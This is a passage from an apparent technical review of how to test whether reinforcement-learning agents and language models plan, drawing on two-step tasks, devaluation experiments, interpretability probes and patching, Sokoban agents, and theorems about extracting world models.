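Other work has used broader changes. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) changes the target running speed of simulated robots and examines where the standard Dreamer agent fails. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that sampling uniformly from the replay buffer can be a poor choice after a sudden change, both for the world model and for the policy, which agrees with the diagnosis from LoCA. But agents in such experiments usually experience the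 change wherever it matters, so good performance can come from fast relearning and is weaker evidence of a world model.

*HRM-Agent* (2025) trains a recurrent reasoning network by reinforcement learning alone to find its way through mazes that change. The network refines its answer over repeated internal passes before each move, and it settles on an answer faster if it starts from the internal state it reached on the previous move. According to the paper, the mazes require deliberate planning and the network reuses computation from earlier steps. If so, its decisions rest partly on an earlier plan, which is neither a new calculation nor a policy stored in the weights. Performance in the mazes can't confirm this by itself. Changing the reward halfway along the route would test whether the network revises an old plan or just carries it out.

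### Adapting the human designs

The two-step task can be used with artificial agents only if the transitions vary during training, and in enough ways that learning a separate response to each arrangement is impractical. Swapping the destinations of A and B after training isn't enough, because an agent that plans using transition probabilities stored in its frozen weights would fail too. With ten options that each lead mainly to a different one of ten states, there are 3,628,800 possible arrangements, so a network that does well on new ones has to learn the current links and use them to choose. One precedent for a more varied task is *On the Reliability and Generalizability of Brain-inspired Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), which trained several kinds of deep agent on a two-stage task in which both the goals and the transition probabilities changed.

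Revaluation tests need less alteration, because an experimenter can change a reward value in a simulator more cleanly than a rat's appetite. The difficulty is preventing the agent from learning during the test. Freezing the weights does this for an ordinary model-free agent, but a meta-reinforcement learning agent can still learn through its internal activity. The experimenter therefore also has to withhold the reward signal, as in the original tests with rats.

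To detect planning at the time of decision, the experimenter should correct the reward in the agent's world model, block all further training of its policy and values, and test it immediately. PlaNet could adapt then, but DreamerV2 would first need to retrain its policy and values on imagined experience. LoCA would also need a version that changes transitions. The local-forgetting method has so far passed only with changed rewards, in environments that are easy to explore, with the goal about 25 actions away. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that changed transitions would alter which states are neighbours, so the agent would also have to keep relearning which states are close together.

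Response times are still useful for networks that can take a variable number of internal steps. Moskovitz and colleagues counted the cycles their agent needed to reach a decision on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in, which may differ from the colour it spells. Like people, the agent took longer when the two conflicted. But if a network reuses earlier computation, a quick decision may only mean it did most of its planning on the previous move. To check this, experimenters would need to clear the network's internal state before some decisions and compare response times with and without clearing.

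Experimenters can also intervene more directly on an artificial agent than on a person. They can limit its search, remove one of its networks, or look for a plan in its activity, as researchers have done with agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

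## What do these tests show about language models?

Researchers can give a language model the two-step task by writing it out as a story. The model reads the instructions and a list of earlier trials, then completes the text with its next choice. A program adds the choice and its result to the list and prompts the model again. The weights stay fixed, so anything the model learns during the task has to come from the prompt.

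### From GPT-3 to 35 models

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it a story in which a treasure hunter boards a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the planet it is named after 70% of the time and the other planet 30%. The treasure hunter then trades with one of two aliens and receives treasure or junk. The chances of getting treasure drift slowly, as in the original task. They ran 200 simulations of 20 rounds each.

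After finding treasure, GPT-3 repeated its first choice less often if the transition had been rare than if it had been common (p < 0.001). After finding junk, it repeated its first choice more often if the transition had been rare (p = 0.01). A planner shows the same pattern, but GPT-3's differences were smaller. The test statistics imply that they were at most about 15 and 6 percentage points, compared with 24 for the simple planner in the earlier worked example.

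Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 took a deliberate, model-based approach, but other results in their paper fit badly with that conclusion. GPT-3 gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three puzzles in a test designed to catch people who don't stop to think. In a causal reasoning task, it also made the same predictions whether the text said that A causes B or that B causes A, although a planner has to use this kind of information.

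In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) turned the two-step task and six other psychology experiments into a benchmark and ran it on 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of LLaMA-2. All are now several generations old. Each model played 100 simulations of 20 rounds. Its *model-basedness* was the coefficient of the reward-by-transition interaction, rescaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 0 and the average person scores 1. The proprietary models that could solve the task scored about 1 or higher, and GPT-4 scored well above 1.

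Larger models were more model-based (a coefficient of 0.48 for size, p < 0.001), while the amount of training text and whether it included computer code made no clear difference. The evidence about size is weaker than the p-value suggests because, by my count, 24 of the 35 models listed were LLaMA-2 or its descendants, and the sizes of several proprietary models were estimates.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested the effect of prompting on five models. Asking a model to break the problem into smaller steps raised model-basedness by 65% on average. Asking it to step back and identify the key concepts first raised it by 119%. They describe this comparison as an initial observation.

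Models that earned more treasure also tended to be more model-based. Planning brings almost no extra reward in this task, so it can't be why they earned more. A likelier explanation is that some models couldn't follow the story well enough to earn treasure or to plan.

### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers strengthen this behaviour with reinforcement learning. In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) ran CogBench on three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model released in 2025 with a "thinking mode" that users can switch on or off. The scores use the same scale, on which the average person scores 1.

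| Model | Model-basedness, thinking off | Model-basedness, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.84 | 5.38 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 2.20 | 6.13 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 3.05 | 6.77 |

The interaction coefficient depends on how consistently an agent follows its values as well as on how it computes them, so a score of 6.77 doesn't mean that a model plans nearly seven times as much as a person. In the earlier example, a pure planner with an inverse temperature of 5 had an interaction of 0.5. Raising the inverse temperature to 50 increases the interaction to 5, although w is still 1. CogBench's score also omits the effect of reward, so a model could have a high model-basedness score and still have a strong model-free influence.

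The paper gives no margin of error for these scores, because the benchmark pools all of a model's choices into one regression. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of choices, describing the data once as a single session of about 25 trials and once as 25 pooled episodes.

Another experiment by Javadov and colleagues suggests that the scores may be noisy. They asked the smallest model each question 20 times, with thinking off and some randomness in the answers, and took the majority vote. Model-basedness fell from 0.84 to −0.08. They attribute the drop to voting, which they say destroys the dependence between one trial and the next. But when a model answers in a word or two, the majority answer should usually be the one it would give without randomness, so some of the drop is probably due to chance.

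### Can so few choices support a weight?

A simulation of 20 rounds includes 19 opportunities to repeat or switch, and about six rare transitions. If the model repeats roughly half its choices, the interaction estimated from one simulation has a standard error of about 0.5. The interaction in one of the human studies described earlier was only 0.20, so a single simulation of this length can't reliably detect an effect of that size.

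Pooling simulations solves much of this problem. The standard error is about 0.1 with 25 simulations and falls to about 0.05 with 100. Pooling is also easier to justify for a language model than for people, since every simulation restarts an identical copy. The pooled data from GPT-3 and CogBench are therefore enough to detect an interaction, but neither project reports w, which would be harder to estimate.

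One obstacle is that all three projects removed the randomness from the models' choices in their main tests. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly it picks among them. At a temperature of 0, it takes the most probable word, so it makes the same choice whether that word's probability is 51% or 99%.

In the example of a surprise win after a rare transition, the hybrid's values for A and B tied at a w of about 0.71. An agent that always takes the better option stays with A whether its w is 0 or 0.6. Other trials have different tie points, so a long and varied record could narrow w to a range. But if the hybrid predicted every choice such an agent made, the fit would keep improving as the inverse temperature rose, so no value would be best. If the hybrid mispredicted some choices, the fit would count them as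 random, even though the agent never chooses randomly.

Researchers can avoid this by recording the model's probabilities, as Binz and Schulz did when they gave GPT-3 choices between gambles. A stay probability of 64% or 78% is far more informative than a single decision to stay. If a model reasons first, the probability depends on the reasoning it has just written, so the experimenter would need to sample many chains of reasoning for the same trial and average the resulting probabilities.

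### The experiment is in the training text

Language models learn from published writing that includes papers about the two-step task and its four bars. Binz and Schulz worried that GPT-3 might have already seen the famous puzzles they gave it as short passages. When they changed the order of the cards in a well-known logic problem, GPT-3 picked different cards. This was one reason they moved on to tasks such as the two-step task, in which a program generates new trials.

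New trials prevent a model from copying a particular sequence of choices, but it could still have learned the general pattern from published papers. Many of them explain that a planner tends to switch choices after a rare transition leads to a reward. A model that applied this explanation as a rule would behave like the reward-as-cue agent of Akam and colleagues, using cached rules learned from the literature.

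Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a way to check whether an experiment can distinguish the process of interest from a continuation of familiar text. An experimenter shows the test materials to at least two language models from other developers and asks them to predict the result, once for a person and once for a language model. If they correctly predict its direction and size, the experiment can't make the distinction. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a study in which GPT-4 gave more anxious questionnaire answers after reading about traumatic events and less anxious ones after a relaxation text. Three forecasting models predicted both changes.

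A correct forecast doesn't show that the tested model lacks the process, since a model that had it would give the same answers. For the two-step task, the forecast also depends on what the model is assumed to imitate. Copying published human behaviour should produce a score near 1, far below Qwen3's scores with thinking on, but copying published descriptions of an ideal planner could produce a much higher score.

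### The spaceships are named after their destinations

In the original experiment, people had to discover which Tibetan character usually led to which state. The CogBench prompt labels its options the spaceship to planet X and the spaceship to planet Y, so the names reveal the common transitions.

This makes a very simple cached policy possible, which names the last planet visited if it gave treasure and the other planet if it gave junk. Suppose the last line of the history says that the traveller boarded the spaceship to planet Y, arrived at planet X and received treasure. The policy names planet X, as a planner would. A model can do this by repeating the planet name that last appeared near the word "treasures", without considering where any spaceship goes.

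Instructions also affect the comparison with people. Feher da Silva and Hare found that people's w is much higher when a story explains the rare transitions. A language model that scores above the average person may do so partly because it had clearer instructions.

These names let an agent do well without using what it was told about where its actions lead. Giving it that information is fine in itself, because a planner can take its world model from the instructions. Misleading names would distinguish planning from copying. If the spaceship labelled X usually flew to Y, and the history made this clear, a planner would choose the right ship and the copying rule the wrong one.

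### Learning in the text, habits in the weights

Before the test, nobody has rewarded the model for choosing planet X. A weak effect of reward over 20 rounds therefore shows that the model does little model-free learning from the text. It provides almost no evidence about cached policies that months of training may have stored in the weights.

GPT-3 probably did have one such habit. In a game with two slot machines, it tended to choose the machine it had seen more often, even when there was no reason to. Binz and Schulz suspect this came partly from training to predict the next word, since a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again. In the two-step task, the hybrid model would capture such a tendency as choice stickiness.

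Schulz and Scheuber start a new conversation to test whether a change is stored only in the earlier text or in the weights. Only a change in the weights remains in the new conversation. If a language agent keeps notes, the experimenter has to remove those too, because the agent would otherwise read its old policy again at the start.

### Written reasoning as a learned action

Qwen3 shows a weaker planner's pattern when its thinking mode is switched off, as people do when they have to do a second task at the same time. This suggests that the model's written reasoning contributes to the pattern, but reasoning can improve a choice without working out any consequences.

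*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) treats thinking as a kind of action. A thought action changes the agent's *thought state* but not the outside world, and it earns no reward. The agent's policy depends on both the thought state and the outside world. For example, when a language model writes a line of reasoning, it changes the text its next words depend on.

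Their example is a corridor of ten places with a goal at one end. The agent has two thought states. Its initial policy is to walk away from the goal in the first and towards it in the second. Every step, including a thought, multiplies the value of later reward by 0.9. Suppose walking straight to the goal from some place is worth 0.59. From the first thought state, the agent's current policy is worth 0, while switching to the second state and then walking is worth 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53. An idealised form of model-free learning therefore selects the thought that switches states.

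With more learning, the agent finds out how to walk to the goal without switching first. Walking there directly is worth 0.59, so the agent stops using the thought. Hanna and Corrado prove that the best possible policy in this setting never thinks. An agent learns to use a thought only if it leads to a thought state in which the agent already acts better.

The thought in this example only gives the agent access to a better policy it had already stored, without any prediction or search. A language model might likewise begin by writing about where each spaceship leads because such text tended to come before correct answers during training. Writing it would then be a cached response to a type of question.

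The model could still be planning in the text it writes next. If it lists the transition probabilities, multiplies them by the values of the planets and picks the larger result, it has computed consequences at the time of decision, whatever made it start the calculation. Kool and colleagues similarly propose that people may use cached values to decide how much to plan.

An experimenter can test whether a model's written calculation affects its choice by changing one fact in the task, such as a spaceship's usual destination, and checking that both the reasoning and the choice change to match. The experimenter can also alter a line of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the final choice never changes when the line is altered, something other than the written calculation probably determined it.

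### Models trained to predict people

Marcel Binz and colleagues made Centaur by training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, using data on more than ten million choices. So when Centaur plays the two-step task, its choices are predictions of what a person would do. Its simulated players range from model-free to model-based, much as real people do. A weight fitted to those choices describes the people Centaur learned to imitate, and is poor evidence of how a language agent would pursue a goal of its own.

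Centaur predicts people's choices well. On a version of the task with magic carpets in place of spaceships, it gave those choices a typical probability of 0.60, compared with 0.54 for the hybrid model and 0.53 for the original Llama.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to treating this success as evidence that Centaur works as people do. Its training rewards agreement with human choices, so good agreement is expected, and many different mechanisms could produce it. The researchers also tried to show that general-purpose models can do nearly as well without such training. Five models with access to a document about the task's rewards gave the human choices typical probabilities between 0.56 and 0.58.

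That experiment is less convincing than the argument. The researchers estimated the probabilities by asking each question 150 times, but took Centaur's directly from the model. The document also included information about the current trial's reward, which a person making the choice would not yet have known. When the researchers removed that information, the two models they retested fell almost to chance.

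Other critics suspected that Centaur mostly extends patterns in a person's earlier choices and ignores the experiment. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this with fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. When they hid the content of the stimuli and the feedback, the models lost about three quarters of their gains from training and did worse than chance, so the models evidently use what happens in the experiment. But a model with only 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on new people in familiar experiments, so predicting human choices well doesn't require an especially capable model. Oh and Gobet regard these models as estimates of how predictable people are, and say the models explain nothing about how people make choices.

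### A devaluation experiment for language agents

To find a habit in the weights, researchers need to train one or start with a behaviour that training is known to have rewarded. Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment that would train a habit, but they report no results from it. They want to know whether an AI agent could help explain compulsion, though the design would suit anyone looking for cached policies in a language agent.

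The experiment uses rewards to train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and the other at length, to give particular responses to particular cues. Suppose the correct response to a red cue earns a coupon, and the correct response to a green cue earns a token. The experimenter then makes the coupon worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless. The final test, which as usual gives no feedback, shows whether the agent still works for coupons.

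As with the rats, an agent could persist because its goal-directed control is weak, with a poor record of which response earns which outcome, or because its habit is strong. Testing the agent's knowledge of the outcomes and silencing the pathway from cue to response inside the network can both help distinguish these explanations.

| Account | When does the agent keep working for coupons? | Does it know what each response earns? | What happens after silencing? |
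|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | after brief and extended training alike | poorly | it still works for coupons |
| Excess habit | only after extended training | yes | it stops working for coupons |

The design also includes a *told copy*, which has had no training but reads a description of the training history. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, reading the description is enough to produce the result, and the experiment hasn't shown that training did anything more. The experimenter first has to check on another task that the agent can use such descriptions, because a weak model might ignore them.

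Silencing provides the best evidence in this design. A language model could imitate the results in the first two columns, because text about habits describes what overtrained animals do. But the model receives the same input before and after silencing, so the input can't explain a change in its behaviour. Silencing requires a separate cue-to-response pathway, which is difficult to find. Schulz and Scheuber leave the silencing column untested where researchers can't separate the agent's habits from its goal-directed control.

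The training step is feasible. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) trains copies of a language model on a game in which the model chooses between two buttons, twice in a row. One copy's rewards depend on its choices, while a second copy receives the same rewards in the same order whatever it chooses. The game has no devaluation phase because it tests whether control over rewards affects later learning, but it shows how to give identical copies different histories of reward.

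The proposed design has some practical problems. In ordinary reward training, the reward is a number used to adjust the weights, and the agent never receives it as input. If the coupon doesn't appear in the text, the agent can't learn that the response to the red cue earns one, and it will fail the knowledge test for a trivial reason. Even if the coupon does appear, the agent may not learn what follows the response if training rewards only the response itself.

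If the agent is told that coupons are now worthless, it may stop pursuing them because it takes the statement as a hint about what the experimenter wants. Changing the reward silently avoids this problem but requires more training, which can alter the agent's other responses because they depend on the same weights. An agent that uses a successor representation also adjusts when a reward changes, so stopping would not prove that the agent plans step by step.

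### What a valid test has to control

A better test would use a task that no paper describes. An agent might have ten tools with invented names, each of which usually returns one of ten kinds of file. The experimenter would shuffle the links between tools and files for every session, so that the agent couldn't infer them from the names or recall them from its training text. The experimenter would tell the agent the links in half the sessions and leave it to discover them in the rest. An agent that succeeded only when told the links could use a world model but not learn one from experience.

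The experimenter should also vary the order and labels of the options, and count refusals and invalid answers separately from choices. Simple simulated agents should play the same sessions, including one that copies the last rewarded name and one that follows the reward-as-cue rules. If any of these agents produces the pattern that is supposed to indicate planning, the experimenter should change the task before testing a language model on it.

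The main measurement would be a revaluation test, in which the experimenter changes the value of one file or the destination of one tool after the agent has learned the task. The experimenter would record the probability of each action, because choices made at a temperature of 0 show only which action is most probable. Running the test with and without written reasoning would show how much the agent's adjustment to the change depends on that reasoning.

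To test whether an agent has formed a habit, researchers should compare the briefly trained, extensively trained and told copies with another copy trained on unrelated material for as long as the extensively trained one. If this copy also fails to adjust, long training has probably damaged the agent's general ability to respond to new information, and the extensively trained copy's failure is not evidence of a habit.

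## Can a network's internals settle the question?

In the mouse experiments, a planner and a latent-state agent made almost the same choices, and no analysis of those choices could tell them apart. With an artificial neural network, researchers can also record the numbers inside it while it works, change some of them, and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Reading a network and editing it

A network's internal numbers are called its *activations*. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from them. The usual kind, a linear probe, scores each possible answer by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose we want to know whether a maze agent represents the box it will reach. We record its activations at the start of many runs, label each recording with the box the agent reached, train the probe on some recordings and test it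 on the rest. If the probe does well on the test, the activations contain enough information to predict the destination.

The agent may not use that information, so researchers also change the activations directly. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run into another. In *steering*, they add a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations. If an agent was about to go right, and patching in activations from a run that went left makes it go left, those activations affect its choice.

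Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a clear case of information that a probe can read but the network doesn't seem to use. They gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and recorded activations at the line break, before the models wrote the second line. In the largest model from each of three families, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the words after it.

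Researchers patched in line-break activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completed lines switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, although patching the last word of the first line worked well. Those two models apparently take the rhyme directly from that word and don't use the information at the line break.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. An internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes a particular later word or idea and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, planning ability increased with size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets. A model could meet this standard without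 comparing any alternatives, so meeting it doesn't show that the model chooses actions by their consequences.

### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence of planning in a model-free agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the level unsolvable with one bad push. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network trained for 250 million steps on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. Its designers gave it no world model and no search procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before every move, and each pass is called a *tick*.

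The researchers guessed that a plan in this game would consist of facts about individual squares. They trained probes for two such facts:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later, and from which direction
- whether it will push a box off the square later, and in which direction

Each probe assigns a square one of five labels, the four directions or "never". Its only input is a layer's 32 activations for that square, so it has just 160 weights. Probes given the raw board instead did far worse. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input improved these probes a lot but hardly improved the ones on the network's activations. The network had evidently already combined information from across the board.

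When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew over successive ticks, some forward from a box and some backward from a target, and several grew at the same time. In some examples, the arrows first followed a short route that was blocked and then changed to a longer one that worked.

To test whether extra time helped, the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks. During the pause, the decoded arrows matched its later moves more and more closely. The pause also let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed, which would not be expected if it were only settling on a bad plan. Among copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those whose future moves the probes predicted best also gained the most from the pause.

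The editing experiments used levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Bush and colleagues added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with patterns from untrained probes.

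| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With untrained patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | With untrained patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Smaller edits would have been more informative. The researchers reapplied the "never" pattern at every step, which discouraged the short route throughout the level. This repeated intervention might have made the agent take the long way without making a new plan. However, in the examples shown, the decoded arrows also changed along the rest of the route, which is evidence against that explanation.

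Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. The probes and the edits give good evidence that this agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, since it comes mostly from selected examples in which the agent abandoned a poor route. Still, those revisions and the benefit of extra ticks are hard to explain if the agent only looks up a stored response to each board.

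The agent also revised its routes when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, as a planner should. But it could see those walls, and the rules for pushing boxes never changed. If each push began to move a box two squares instead of one, the agent would presumably keep planning with the old rule stored in its weights.

### Good values and bad choices

Sokoban agents that plan well also tend to play well, but language agents can fail at simple tasks even when a probe finds the right answer in their activations. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on two tasks.

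In the first task, the agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid to reach a goal and discovers obstacles only when it is next to them. The prompt lists everything the agent has found so far. The researchers defined the value of a move by the length of the shortest remaining path, treating unexplored cells as free. They trained a linear probe to predict the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

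The second task is WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product that fits a request. Nobody can calculate the exact value of clicking on a product, so the researchers let the model continue from each click 40 times and averaged the final rewards. Their probe then predicted which of two products had the higher average.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the policy right | Both wrong |
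|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

Luo and colleagues call the gap *value-policy dissociation*. On the grid, the probe found the best move in at least about 98% of states, while the models chose wrongly in a third to three fifths of them. In the shop, the models chose the better product only about half the time. However, the researchers kept only pages where repeated sampling had produced at least two different choices, so the models were already undecided and these were not typical shopping decisions.

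If the probe reads values the model has computed, these agents resemble the people in the mouse-tracking experiment, who knew where each option led but did not choose accordingly. A revaluation test would classify such an agent as relying on a cached policy, and couldn't show that the agent already had the correct values.

### Did the probe do the work?

The model may not have computed those values. The grid prompt states the agent's position, the goal, the known obstacles and the condition of each neighbouring cell. If the activations separately record that the goal is above the agent and that the cell above is blocked, a probe can learn to lower its score for "up" when both are present. On such a small grid, a few rules like this might pick the right move in most states. The probe also had an advantage over the model because it was trained on the correct answers for 1,200 maps.

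Luo and colleagues compared their probes with two simple rules. The grid rule minimised the distance to the goal while ignoring obstacles, and the shop rule picked the product whose description shared the most words with the request. Neither comparison shows how well a probe could do with the prompt's contents alone. Bush and colleagues did include an input-only baseline, by training probes on the raw board.

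Some evidence suggests that the network does part of the computation. A second linear probe predicted the distance to the goal from every free cell on the grid at once, and it did much better than the simple rule where an obstacle forced a detour. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't search for a path. The network must therefore have combined some information about obstacles and distance, but this doesn't show that it worked out the value of each move.

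If the model chooses moves by the values that the probe reads, raising a move's decoded value should make the model more likely to choose it. Luo and colleagues tested this by steering along the probe's own directions and found small, inconsistent effects. We would expect this result whether the model computes values but fails to use them or the values exist only in the probe's output, so the experiment doesn't show which is true.

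Their second method, *Natural Value Transport*, worked better. For the grid, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked. They recorded how the activations and the decoded values changed within each pair, and fitted a matrix B so that

change in activations ≈ B × change in values

To favour a move, they multiplied the desired change in values by B and added the result to the activations. In the later layers, this shifted the models' preferences fairly consistently. Random patterns of the same size didn't, and neither did patterns made by the same method with the correspondence scrambled.

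The method finds activations that affect choices, but these needn't represent value. Blocking a cell changes both the values of several moves and the model's record of where the obstacles are. An edit built from such pairs might work by making the model act as if a path were blocked. In the shop, the researchers fitted B to differences between good and bad products, so the edit could reflect any feature that good products tend to share.

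Luo and colleagues then combined the two tools, using the probe to identify the best action at each decision and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it.

| Model | Grid success, before and after | Average shop reward (0 to 1), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

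The smaller grid improvements could easily be due to chance, since each was measured on only 100 maps. The controller also replaced any move into a wall or known obstacle with the highest-scoring valid move, which may account for some of the gain if the unsteered agents' moves were not corrected in the same way. Even a large gain would not show that the model had computed the values, because a separate route-finding program could have supplied the same commands.

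In a better test, the experimenter would first train a probe on the contents of the prompt, to measure how much a probe can compute by itself. The experimenter would then remove the decoded values from the model's activations while leaving the map intact. If the model's choices became worse, it must have been using those values at least some of the time.

### When to look

A probe's result also depends on when researchers apply it. Luo and colleagues read GPT-OSS-20B's activations before it had written any reasoning, but the model chose its action after reasoning briefly. Some of the gap between probe and policy may therefore have arisen during that reasoning.

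*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the same model's activations before and after reasoning, on larger grids that it could see in full. Before reasoning, probes recovered a rough map and plans several moves long. Afterwards, the activations contained less information about the wider layout and more about the next move. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with what the probes recovered. But recovering the map required a non-linear probe, which can combine information in more complicated ways than a linear one, so it is harder to rule out that the probe computed part of the map itself.

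Plans may also develop as a model writes. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two small models, Llama and Qwen, to list 60 random guesses of people's heights. Activations early in a list predicted the third number ahead poorly. Later in the list, they explained nearly 80% of its variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. Yan and colleagues think human-written prompts are slightly unfamiliar to a model, so its first plans are unreliable and improve as its own text accumulates.

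A simpler explanation is that the models' lists may have become repetitive, since the models always took the most probable next word. The next number in a repeating list is predictable even if no plan produced the list. Yan and colleagues did not edit the activations, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

If that account is right, a test that records only an agent's first action, or a revaluation test with a single choice, could underestimate the agent's planning. An experimenter could check this by letting the agent write some unrelated text before the test and seeing whether the results change.

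### What a capable agent must know

Another approach is to work out what an agent must know to behave as well as it does. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an experimenter can extract an accurate world model from its choices without looking inside the agent.

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, where the transition probabilities never change and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance,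 where δ is its failure rate.

The extraction works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose we want to know how often action A leads to state a in a version of the two-step task that always returns to the start. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can take action A ten times and reach state a at most r times, or do the same and reach state a more than r times. Each option begins with a different action, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen.

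If the true probability is 0.7 and r is 6, the chance of reaching a at most six times is 35%, so a good agent bets on more than six. If r is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the agent bets on at most seven. A perfect agent switches its bet between r = 6 and r = 7 only if the true probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more trials narrow that range.

For a transition with probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that

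error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.7, an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of up to 100 subgoals has an error of at most 0.07. With 1,000 subgoals, the error is at most 0.02. Even an agent that fails half the time has an error of at most 0.09 with 100 subgoals, so competence over long sequences can make up for frequent failure. But for a transition that occurs 1% of the time, the bound at 100 subgoals and a 10% failure rate is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could be ignorant of rare events.

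The result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is competent only at goals due immediately after its first action, its choices need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem gives.

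*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half. The limit exists because an agent that tosses a coin between the two sides of a bet gets at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices carry no information.

Cifuentes also found simpler bets that work for agents without randomness. For example, the agent might choose between reaching a on r trials in a row and missing it on a single trial. If it reaches a with probability 0.7, three successes in a row have a 34% chance and a miss has a 30% chance, so the agent prefers the successes. Four in a row have only a 24% chance, so it switches to the miss. That switch places the probability between 0.68 and 0.72. With these bets, the error falls roughly in proportion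 to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√n.

### Why a world model is no proof of planning

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, suppose an agent chooses its ten-trial bets from a stored list, with the entry "more than r" for every r up to 6 and "at most r" from 7 onwards. An experimenter could extract the probability of 0.7 from this list as easily as from a planner. Whatever process wrote the list had to take the probability into account, but the agent only looks up an entry.

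A successful extraction is weaker evidence of planning than the general competence that the theorem assumes. The number of possible goals grows extremely fast with n, so it is reasonable to argue that an agent of realistic size that handles all of them must be computing its answers, because no table could hold them all. But the extraction for one transition uses only about n of those goals, and an agent could have memorised the answers to those.

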